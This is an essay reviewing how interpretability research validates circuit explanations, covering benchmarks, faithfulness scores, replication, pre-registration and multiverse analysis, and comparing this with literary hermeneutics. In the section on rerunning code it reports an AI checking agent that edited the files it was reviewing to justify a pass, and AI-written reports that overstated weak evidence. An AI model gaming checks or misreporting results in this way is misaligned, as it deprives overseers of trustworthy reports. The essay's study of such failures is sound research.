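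The benchmark has shown clear differences between some methods. Distributed alignment search was the best at finding variables, while features from sparse autoencoders, a popular choice, were no better than ordinary neurons. The benchmark has also helped researchers improve on one another's methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used it. One team averaged the scores that four existing methods gave to each connection, which raised the performance ratio on GPT-2's indirect object task from 2.30, the best earlier result, to 2.43. Another team modified an existing method to discard connections whose estimated effect switched between helpful and harmful across samples of prompts. The gains were mostly small, and only three teams entered the circuit track.

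Researchers got better at finding circuits that score well on the benchmark, but a good score doesn't establish what a circuit computes. The track for variables has a more serious problem. On two-digit addition, no method found a convincing variable for carrying a one. Mueller and colleagues thought that the models might not have such a variable, or might store it in a way that only a more complex map could find. Sutter, Yao and colleagues later used a more flexible map to produce a carry variable in one of the same models, Llama-3.1-8B, but found good evidence that the model doesn't use it. The benchmark rewards successful swaps, so it would presumably have rewarded this variable. The only team in this track of the competition improved its scores partly by using non-linear maps, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

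Shared material can still help researchers discover what an explanation has left out. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* tested whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers, using the indirect object circuit and several settings from the benchmark. Many circuits matched the correct answers closely but missed most of the errors. The indirect object circuit reproduced only 14.2 per cent of the model's errors. Restoring certain attention heads that the circuit had omitted raised this to 75.1 per cent on new examples and reduced agreement on correct answers by less than half a percentage point. Adding random heads helped less. Because the original circuit was a published list of heads, the researchers could specify exactly which ones to add.

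### Networks with a known algorithm inside

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built 86 small transformers with known circuits for *InterpBench*, so researchers can check whether a method finds the right circuit. A benchmark on a model such as GPT-2 can't show this, because nobody knows its true circuit.

Gupta and colleagues started mostly from Tracr, a tool that converts a program directly into a transformer's weights. Most of those weights are zero, which makes the result very unlike a trained network, so they trained new transformers to follow the same algorithms. During training, they made matching swaps of internal values in the known algorithm and the new network, and penalised the network if the outputs differed. Because components outside the intended circuit could still influence the answer, they also swapped those components' activations and penalised any change in the output.

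Earlier researchers compared two methods of finding circuits, ACDC and subnetwork probing, mainly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, and saw no clear difference. On 16 networks with planted circuits, however, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004).

Gupta and colleagues describe their networks as a worst-case test, meaning that a method that fails on them will also fail on large models. But their training method left the networks with very small gradients, and subnetwork probing relies on gradients, so the probing may have failed for a reason that doesn't apply to other networks. Results from Mueller and colleagues' *MIB* benchmark, which also has a planted circuit, are further evidence against the worst-case claim. One method, which measures the effect of patching each connection separately, ranked the planted connections worse than a random ordering (0.28 against 0.44, where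 1 is perfect). On GPT-2, the same method found the circuits that came closest to the full model. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have run this slow method on too few examples.

A method that succeeds on planted circuits may not succeed on models trained in the usual way. The training penalty on components outside the planted circuit removes backups and duplicate routes, so each network has one circuit in one place. Normally trained models often have several components that can do the same job, which is a common reason researchers report different circuits. A method could recover every planted circuit and still find only one of several routes in GPT-2. Researchers could train the networks in a more ordinary way, but then they would be less sure which algorithm the networks had learned.

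Researchers can also use planted circuits to test the measures themselves. In ten of these networks, Geng and colleagues compared the true circuit with altered circuits of the same size. When the replacement activations came from other prompts, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in at most 9.3 per cent of pairs in any network. When they were zeros, the figure reached 77.2 per cent in one network. This seems a strong argument against using zeros, though some of the failures may come from how Gupta and colleagues built the networks. They had trained the networks using swaps between inputs, and found that components outside the circuit do affect the output when set to zero.

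### Review after publication

A good method can still produce a finding that doesn't hold in other networks. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) criticizes most circuit studies for examining a single model, often at a single point in its training. When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 small, they usually don't know whether GPT-2 medium has it too, or whether another training run would have produced it.

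Some researchers check published findings, but their results are easy to miss. Lan and colleagues give an example from the comments on a post on the forum LessWrong. A researcher had retested the indirect object circuit with causal scrubbing, a stricter test than the original, and recovered only a fraction of the original effect. The researcher wasn't sure how to interpret the numbers, and people who read only the paper would not know about the retest.

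Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for replications, negative results and unfinished experiments, where people could add comments at any time and get credit for small contributions. Researchers could use what they learned there to write guidelines, which would stay open to revision. The platform would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. If an assumption turned out to be false, the platform would mark the claims that depend on it as dubious and alert the people following them.

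For example, the three-step account of the indirect object task assumes that the isolated circuit works as it does inside the full model. Nainani and colleagues found that it sometimes doesn't, which would have triggered an alert. Automatically downgrading the account would have been too blunt, though, because their study also recovered every head of the original circuit on longer sentences. Someone still has to judge how much a claim depends on each assumption. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this and would let researchers keep rival versions of the same record.

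Their platform has no users yet, as they acknowledge. They argue mainly from precedents in other fields, such as the rules on what biologists must report about experiments that measure the activity of many genes at once. These precedents show that a field can agree on standards, but not how much more reliable the standards made its findings. Some automated tools already keep a simpler record. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), an AI agent trying to explain a component receives a list of the hypotheses that earlier tests refuted and must say why they failed before proposing another.

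### Running the code

Reviewers seldom have time to rerun the experiments in a paper. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent do this for 30 interpretability projects, 20 produced by AI systems and ten by people. The agent used a checklist to judge whether the claims matched the evidence, the code ran and reproduced the results, and the findings extended to new models or data. More than 90 per cent of the projects failed at least one check on reproducibility, and 80 per cent failed at least one on coherence.

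These figures aren't a good estimate of how much published research is wrong. AI systems produced most of the projects, and a project passed a check only if the agent passed it in three separate runs. Some checks concerned minor faults, such as repeated code, but other failures were serious. One AI-written report said the evidence "strongly supports" its circuit for the indirect object task, although the circuit's measured performance was −4.2 per cent of the model's. Another report called a circuit important when ablating it did less damage than a random ablation. In one of the human-written projects, the code for two reported experiments was missing.

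Three of the researchers also checked the projects by hand, with one person on each. They found 87 problems, of which the agent caught 67. The agent also reported 51 that they had missed, though some of these reflect different readings of the checklist. When it could not run the code, its agreement with the human reviewers fell from over 80 per cent to about 45 per cent. The agent was much faster than the reviewers, who needed an average of 2.2 hours per project, but in early runs it sometimes edited the files it was checking to justify a pass.

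Rerunning an experiment can show that a result is real, but not that its explanation is right. Stander and colleagues' interventions on group networks would probably give the same results if rerun. But networks that can't use cosets responded in much the same way, so those results are weak evidence for the coset explanation.

### Deciding in advance what would count

Pre-registration came to interpretability from fields such as psychology. In 2011, the psychologists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn argued that researchers who choose their analysis after seeing the data can make almost anything look statistically significant. If there is no real effect and a researcher runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. In practice, analyses of one data set overlap, so the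 true figure would usually be lower, but a reader who sees only the successful test can't correct for the others.

Researchers who pre-register a study publish their hypothesis, planned analysis and criterion for success before they collect the data. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a pre-registered study of models that write code, relies on the principle that the data that suggested a hypothesis can't also be used to test it severely. Its rules allowed the researchers one further test of an effect they noticed while exploring, with a fixed hypothesis and fresh data.

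Researchers can pre-register a test of what a circuit does once they have found it. For example, a team that has explored the weekday network and suspects that it counts could predict in writing that altering the state thought to represent Wednesday should change the answer to "Three days after Tuesday is" but not to "Three days after Friday is". Before running the test, they would also specify the new sentences, the type of intervention and the minimum effect size. If the prediction failed, they would have to report it. *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026), a study of how models learn, has the same requirement and lists the registered tests that its researchers have not yet run.

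*Explanation Multiplicity* is the most complete example of preregistration in circuit research. Before the main run, Mahale fixed the thresholds for each prediction and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. A dated log recorded every later change to the plan and whether Mahale had already seen the result it affected. Mahale reported that one prediction failed and that another succeeded on the registered measure, although its effect was too small to meet the threshold at six of the ten circuit sizes. The drawback was that Mahale had to keep a threshold rule that rejected more than half of the settings and affected some metrics far more than others.

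### Reporting many defensible settings

Pre-registration stops researchers from choosing a convenient analysis after seeing the results, but the analysis they register may still give an unusual result. In 2016, Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every reasonable version of an analysis and report all the results. *IPMAN* (2026) describes this method and related ones, including the specification curve, which displays the results of many versions side by side.

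Mahale turned the idea into a procedure for deciding which circuit claims to accept. Researchers would run every combination of settings that a competent analyst could defend, then use a fixed program to turn each resulting circuit into a claim, as Mahale did for GPT-2 small. They would accept a claim if enough of the combinations, for example 80 or 95 per cent, led to it. They would also report how many combinations they discarded and whether the result depends on circuit size. The most common claim about the indirect object circuit fell far short of 80 per cent.

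Agreement across settings doesn't make a claim true, because all the settings may share a false assumption. Disagreement can also mislead when analyses address different questions. For example, a metric that measures the lead of "Mary" over "John" may well produce a different circuit from one that measures the lead of "Mary" over "the". *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) points out that researchers need to know which analyses address the same question and which rely on the same assumption. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) adds that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide a real effect.

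Researchers also disagree about how to read the results. According to *IPMAN*, about a quarter of multiverse analyses focus on an overall estimate, whereas methodologists tend to recommend examining the individual versions. Mahale's study supports the methodologists, since its headline rate of disagreement fell by more than half when the comparison did not depend on circuit size. The computation required is a further limit. Mahale could run thousands of combinations on GPT-2 small, but researchers studying a model with billions of parameters may have to choose a few settings in advance.

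### Standards in a young field

One objection to all these practices is that interpretability is too young to know which standards it needs. Lan and colleagues accept that the field benefited from starting without rules, but think it now has enough experience to agree on minimal ones, provided that anyone can challenge them.

Faithfulness scores show why the worry is reasonable. Mueller and colleagues based their circuit rankings on faithfulness in 2025, and in 2026 Geng and colleagues showed that the worse of two circuits can score higher on it. If journals had required a high ranking, they might have rejected better circuits. Rules about what to report are less risky than rules about which measure to use. If a paper states its assumptions and includes its code, other researchers can recalculate the results when a measure turns out to be faulty.

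A checklist can also give people false confidence. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might copy a standard list of assumptions without thinking, and their templates could make this easier. Bai and colleagues say that passing their checks doesn't guarantee good research, and that yes-or-no questions work badly when the evidence is mixed. Authors would find it harder to give a stock answer if they had to state the most plausible rival explanation and an experiment that could distinguish it from their own, because the answer would depend on the network.

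## How far does the comparison between reading texts and explaining networks hold?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that interpreting a text and interpreting a machine are the same activity, with the same principles. *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* (Dennett, 1990) gives the example of the Antikythera mechanism, a set of bronze gears from an ancient Greek shipwreck. It might have been a clock, or machinery for moving a statue. Scholars calculated how fast its wheels turned and found that it would have modelled the planets' motions accurately, as astronomers then understood them, so it was almost certainly a planetarium. They didn't need to know what its maker intended. If Dennett is right, the standards for choosing between readings of a poem or novel should also help researchers choose between proposed circuits in a network.

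### Published comparisons

Most writing that connects hermeneutics with neural networks is about the text that models produce. In *Computational Hermeneutics*, Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) argue that judging such text is like asking whether Andy Warhol's soup cans criticise or celebrate consumerism, a question with several valid answers. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) reports that Pinell used Gadamer's ideas to argue that language models have not acquired natural language. In *The Hermeneutic Turn of AI*, Demichelis (2024) draws a parallel between deep learning and hermeneutics, partly to demystify the idea of human-like AI.

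Kommers and colleagues also compare the transformer itself to a reader. They suggest that its attention heads carry out the hermeneutic circle, because they relate each word to the whole sequence and back again. This fits models such as GPT-2 only loosely, since their heads can't use later positions. When GPT-2 reaches the last line of a poem, it can't go back and revise what it stored for the first line the way a reader would. The comparison also doesn't help researchers choose between two accounts of a network, because it concerns how the network processes text.

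Some humanists have looked inside the models. Liu (2020), in *Humans in the Loop*, takes the existence of interpretability research as a sign that machine learning raises basic problems of interpretation. Dobson (2023), in *On reading and interpreting black box deep neural networks*, recommends several ways to study transformers, including ablation. Dobson also compares their layers to two kinds of interpretation described by the German philosopher Friedrich Schleiermacher. Lower layers tend to handle general features of language, like grammatical interpretation, and higher layers what is specific to a context, like technical interpretation. But technical interpretation was meant to recover an author's individual way of thinking, and nothing in a network's upper layers corresponds to that.

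*Interpretative Interfaces* (Benabdallah, 2026) starts from Wolfgang Iser's view that readers produce meaning by filling the gaps in a text. Benabdallah is designing a tool that lets non-experts pick a word, follow its representation through the layers of GPT-2 and attach notes, as medieval readers did in the margins of manuscripts. The tool will draw the layers in many styles, because Benabdallah thinks there is no single correct way to see them. Benabdallah is right about drawings, since GPT-2 small stores 768 numbers for each position and any flat picture of them loses something. But it doesn't follow that two conflicting notes about what the model does can both be right. Benabdallah expects the notes to form "a cumulative record" but describes no way to find and remove a mistaken one.

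None of these works addresses whether the standards for choosing between readings of a text would also work for choosing between rival circuits. Any answer has to be pieced together from disputes in the two fields and remains a proposal that neither field has examined.

### Parts and wholes

In both fields, coherence is not enough to choose between rival interpretations. Brooks and Bateson each interpreted Wordsworth's poem in a way that fits every line, and tens of thousands of explanations fit all the outputs of one XOR network. A faithfulness score also measures coherence, because it shows how well the chosen parts of a network work together, not whether the network normally uses them that way.

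A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's activations by adding features together. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) makes the related point that this does not show the features are the meaningful parts of the activations. Grindrod imagines printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Many of the strips would be interchangeable, so we could rebuild many words from shared strips, but we could learn nothing from the strips about what the words mean. Grindrod accepts that features people can interpret are better evidence than the strips.

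The role of a part also depends on the whole. Grindrod examines the features that activate at "growing" when a small model reads "growing grim about the mouth", a phrase from the opening of *Moby-Dick*. According to an automatic description, one of these features responds to words for physical action and effort, which doesn't fit a gloomy expression well. Grindrod looked at the passages that activate the feature most strongly and found verbs that go with parts of the body, as in "her nostrils flared", which fit "mouth" much better. A critic does something similar when they turn to a poet's other poems to understand a puzzling word in one of them.

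However, a word and an attention head depend on their surroundings in different ways. When researchers ablate GPT-2's name mover heads, other heads start doing something new, whereas a poem's words stay the same when readers reinterpret it. Researchers can measure this change in the heads, but a critic can't remove a stanza from "A slumber did my spirit seal" and find out what Wordsworth would then have meant by "rocks".

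### Concepts and settings as prejudgements

Gadamer's claim that nobody reads without prejudgements seems to hold for interpretability. In *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) observe that people who develop explanation methods build in their own assumptions about which kinds of explanation exist and are useful. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) identifies a central assumption of mechanistic interpretability, that people can understand a network's mechanisms if they look carefully enough. Researchers also make assumptions when they choose an experiment's settings. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports that differences in assumptions, goals and settings make it hard to judge how well sparse autoencoders work.

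The settings used to find a circuit are easier to deal with than the prejudgements Gadamer had in mind. He thought readers can't know in advance which of their expectations will mislead them, and a critic can't test those expectations by rereading Wordsworth with a different education each time. Mahale could list the settings, try them in every combination and see which ones changed the conclusion most.

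Concepts are harder to vary. All of Mahale's combinations assumed that the explanation would be a subset of GPT-2's components. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) discusses a similar assumption at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic has a second language model describe each feature and predict the feature's activity from that description. The feature's interpretability score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. A bad description can therefore fail, whereas the reading that Fish's students gave of the names on the blackboard could not. But the second model can use only the concepts it has, so a low score may mean that the description is wrong or that no familiar concept fits. The paper points out that Anthropic acknowledges this gap between features and human concepts, yet relies on the two matching to learn how models work.

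### Meaning and significance

Hirsch's distinction between meaning and significance corresponds fairly well to the distinction between what a network computes and what an explanation of it is useful for. The neurons that led CLIP to misclassify a labelled apple work the same way wherever people use the model, but they matter more when it is used in an airport scanner than in a photo album. The distinction also matters because being able to control a model with a direction doesn't show that the model relies on that direction when nobody interferes.

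The comparison is weaker where Hirsch's argument requires a text to have a single meaning, because we can truthfully describe the weekday network either as adding three or as turning an arrow. Which description explains better depends on what someone wants to do with it. An explanation's significance therefore affects which meaning a researcher reports, as Gadamer would expect, but it doesn't affect whether the arrow turns.

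Networks also raise a question about meaning that Hirsch's distinction doesn't cover. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside a model, such as a direction, and for the thing it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first a representation's vehicle and the second its content. Experiments can show how a vehicle affects later layers. Working out a vehicle's content is more like reading, because it involves judging what the vehicle's function is.

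### Experiments that critics can't run

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers of hermeneutics don't judge the success of understanding by whether it comes from a repeatable experiment. Interpretability researchers can often test their explanations with such experiments. Wang and colleagues, for example, wrote sentences in which a name and its position gave conflicting signals, to find out which of the two certain heads pass on. Brooks could have run a similar test on the last line of "A slumber" only if Wordsworth had written a version without the trees and said whether it still consoled him.

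Experiments can also mislead because an intervention disturbs the system it is supposed to explain. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finch research. If experimenters briefly silence a region of the bird's brain, its singing suffers at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers. The brief silencing also disrupts downstream circuits, so it exaggerates the region's own contribution. Misreading a poem does not alter its text, although an editor can, as those who deleted "Frowe" from Walther's song did.

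Retraining provides a different kind of evidence because it produces a new network, which is like another poem by the same poet. Hirsch wanted critics to judge a doubtful case by a class of similar cases, but Wordsworth wrote only a few Lucy poems, and scholars disagree about whether they belong together. Researchers can train as many networks as they can afford, varying only the random starting point. Even so, the class supports only a judgement of probability. In nine of He and colleagues' ten training runs, three heads or fewer were enough to carry the answer, but the tenth needed more.

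We can treat Fish's blackboard exercise as a null baseline, like a random network, because nobody had written the names on the board as a poem. If students can find Christian symbols in a reading assignment, then finding such symbols in a real poem by reading the same way is weak evidence that the poet put them there. Critics could run this kind of check more often, but it would test only their way of reading. The random networks in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* have the same limitation. They can show that a method finds too much, but they can't help us choose between two explanations that both do better than chance.

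### What could replace the author?

Hirsch made the author's meaning the standard because it gives critics a common target. A network has no such target, because nobody meant anything by its weights. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's words, neural networks "aren't built; they're grown". This matters for theories that tie interpretation to intention. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) reports that the legal philosopher Joseph Raz linked the interpretation of law to the lawmaker's intention as long as the law comes from deliberate lawmaking, and that Fish considers interpretation impossible without intention. If Fish is right, explaining a network isn't interpretation.

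Other theorists would think the absence of an author matters little. *The question of AI authorship* (2026) quotes the critics W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley, who wrote in 1946 that the author's intention is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging whether a literary work succeeds. Dennett extends their view to robots. A robot's designers may have lost the plans, and the robot may have changed in response to its surroundings in ways they can't follow, so their opinion about its internal states is useful evidence but not conclusive.

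Researchers still need a standard that can prove them wrong. The weights could serve as one because they are complete and, unlike Wordsworth's intentions, can be inspected by anyone with a copy. But they correspond to the words of a poem, which Hirsch rejected as a standard because marks alone represent nothing. Unlike marks, weights let us run the network and reject any explanation that predicts the wrong activations. However, they don't determine how much detail an explanation may leave out. If matching the weights were the only standard, the best explanation would be a full record of the calculation.

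The training objective is the closest thing to an intention, because it helps explain why the weights have the values they do. But predicting the next word is too general an objective to specify how a language model should find the recipient of a drink. Networks also fall short of their objectives. Dennett recommends assuming that a thing does its job well, so an object that would have pitted cherries badly is less likely to be a cherry-pitter. For a language model, this assumption favours explanations that leave out its mistakes, such as the indirect object circuit, which didn't account for most of GPT-2's errors. Dennett expects such assumptions to fail sometimes and uses the failures to find out what he has overlooked, so the assumptions are a reasonable source of hypotheses but a poor standard for judging them.

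Many models have had more than one objective, because developers first train them on general text and then adjust them for particular tasks. Dobson notes that the effects of the two stages are difficult to separate. Researchers have also concentrated on describing the mechanisms that networks learn, and according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, much remains to be done to explain how and why those mechanisms form. With a better theory of training, the objective might serve as evidence, as Wordsworth's attitudes in 1798 do, by making one explanation more probable than another.

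A network's behaviour on new inputs is a better check, because researchers can't fit an explanation to answers they haven't yet seen. Dobson thinks this behaviour may reveal more about how a model works than its training data do. Williams and colleagues recommend looking at unusual cases and at patterns of failure typical of one algorithm. If the weekday network uses a table that stops at seven days, it may fail on "Nine days after Tuesday is", while a network that counts may still answer correctly. But this check can't distinguish two algorithms that give the same output for every input, and researchers have to decide how different an input must be to count as new.

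The most workable standard for judging explanations is probably how the network's activations and outputs respond to a stated set of inputs and interventions. This could distinguish a network that counts from one that looks up answers, even if both were always right. Researchers have to choose the set, and Makelov and colleagues disagreed with their critics about which interventions should count. Literary critics, in Hirsch's account, face a similar choice, because they can't deduce from a text that they should aim at the author's meaning. But once researchers have agreed on a set, they can check an explanation directly against the network, while critics can't check a reading against what Wordsworth had in mind.

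Dennett would object that no such standard can settle what a component is for. He argues that if we looked in someone's brain for a record of what they intended, we would only find another text to interpret. He once umpired a baseball game and signalled "out" with his thumb while shouting "safe", and afterwards he couldn't say which he had meant. His objection applies to the names researchers give components. Calling a head a "name mover" suggests that its job is to copy names, although it may copy other words in other tasks. Researchers can test what the head copies and when, just as scholars could calculate how the Antikythera wheels turned. They can leave open whether the head is "for" names without giving up any of their predictions.

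### Which criteria become tests?

All four of Hirsch's criteria have counterparts for networks, but they differ in how much they can decide.

| Hirsch's criterion | Counterpart for a network | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: the language permitted the reading | The network's design and task permit the algorithm | It can rule out an explanation. Networks that add modulo 53 can't use cosets, because their group has no suitable subgroups. |
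| Correspondence: the reading accounts for all the wording | The explanation accounts for the weights and the mistakes | It can show how much an explanation leaves out. |
| Generic appropriateness: the reading suits the kind of text | The explanation suits what similar networks do | It can make an explanation more or less probable. |
| Coherence: the parts fit together | The chosen components reproduce the output | It can reject explanations that fail, but can't choose between those that pass. |

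Correspondence gains the most from being applied to networks instead of texts. Critics can argue about whether a reading of an eight-line poem neglects one of the lines, but they have no agreed way to measure the neglect. Compact proofs provide such a measure for networks, because each omission from an explanation can lower the accuracy that a researcher can guarantee.

Betti's canons about the interpreter are harder to apply to networks. He asked interpreters to retrace the creative process in their own experience, but a network has no such process to retrace. Gadamer's suggestion that time helps to separate good prejudgements from bad ones applies only indirectly. A third account largely settled the dispute over group networks within about a year and a half, but that was because Wu and colleagues examined the neurons' tables more closely.

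Ricoeur's idea that rival readings test one another is more powerful when applied to neural networks, because researchers can create new evidence. A critic disputing a reading of a poem can cite only the lines already in it, including any that an opponent overlooked. If no existing sentence distinguishes between two explanations of a network, a researcher can write one that does.

### Does the answer depend on the question?

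For Gadamer, what we understand depends on the questions we bring. Interpretability researchers include a similar idea in their definition of an explanation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a mechanistic explanation as always relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples. Two explanations can contradict each other only if they answer the same question, so researchers need to state their questions before they can correct each other.

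Findings may not accumulate if researchers leave their questions unstated. The indirect object circuit has 26 heads or three, depending on what researchers require the heads to do. A newcomer who knew only the name of the task might think one of the figures was a mistake. Researchers whose explanation was refuted could also claim they had been asking a different question. They can't easily do this if they wrote the question down before the experiment.

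Questions can also change without making earlier findings useless. Hu and colleagues describe how neuroscientists first treated cells that respond to faces as an answer to how the brain represents objects. Later researchers asked separately what information many cells carry together, how that information changes from stage to stage, and how other cells use it. These questions can have different answers. For example, experimenters can detect the category of an object a person is looking at from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will classify the object. The face cells still respond to faces, but neuroscientists no longer take them as a complete answer.

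Kommers and colleagues say that several valid interpretations of a cultural work can coexist. That may be true of Warhol's soup cans, but the weekday network can't both pass through Wednesday and skip it on the same run. Gadamer's claim would threaten accumulation in interpretability if the answer depended on who asked as well as on what was asked. Researchers can test this by applying different methods to the same fully specified question. When Miller and colleagues ran three search methods with the same kind of ablation that the reference circuit assumed, all three found the same circuit.
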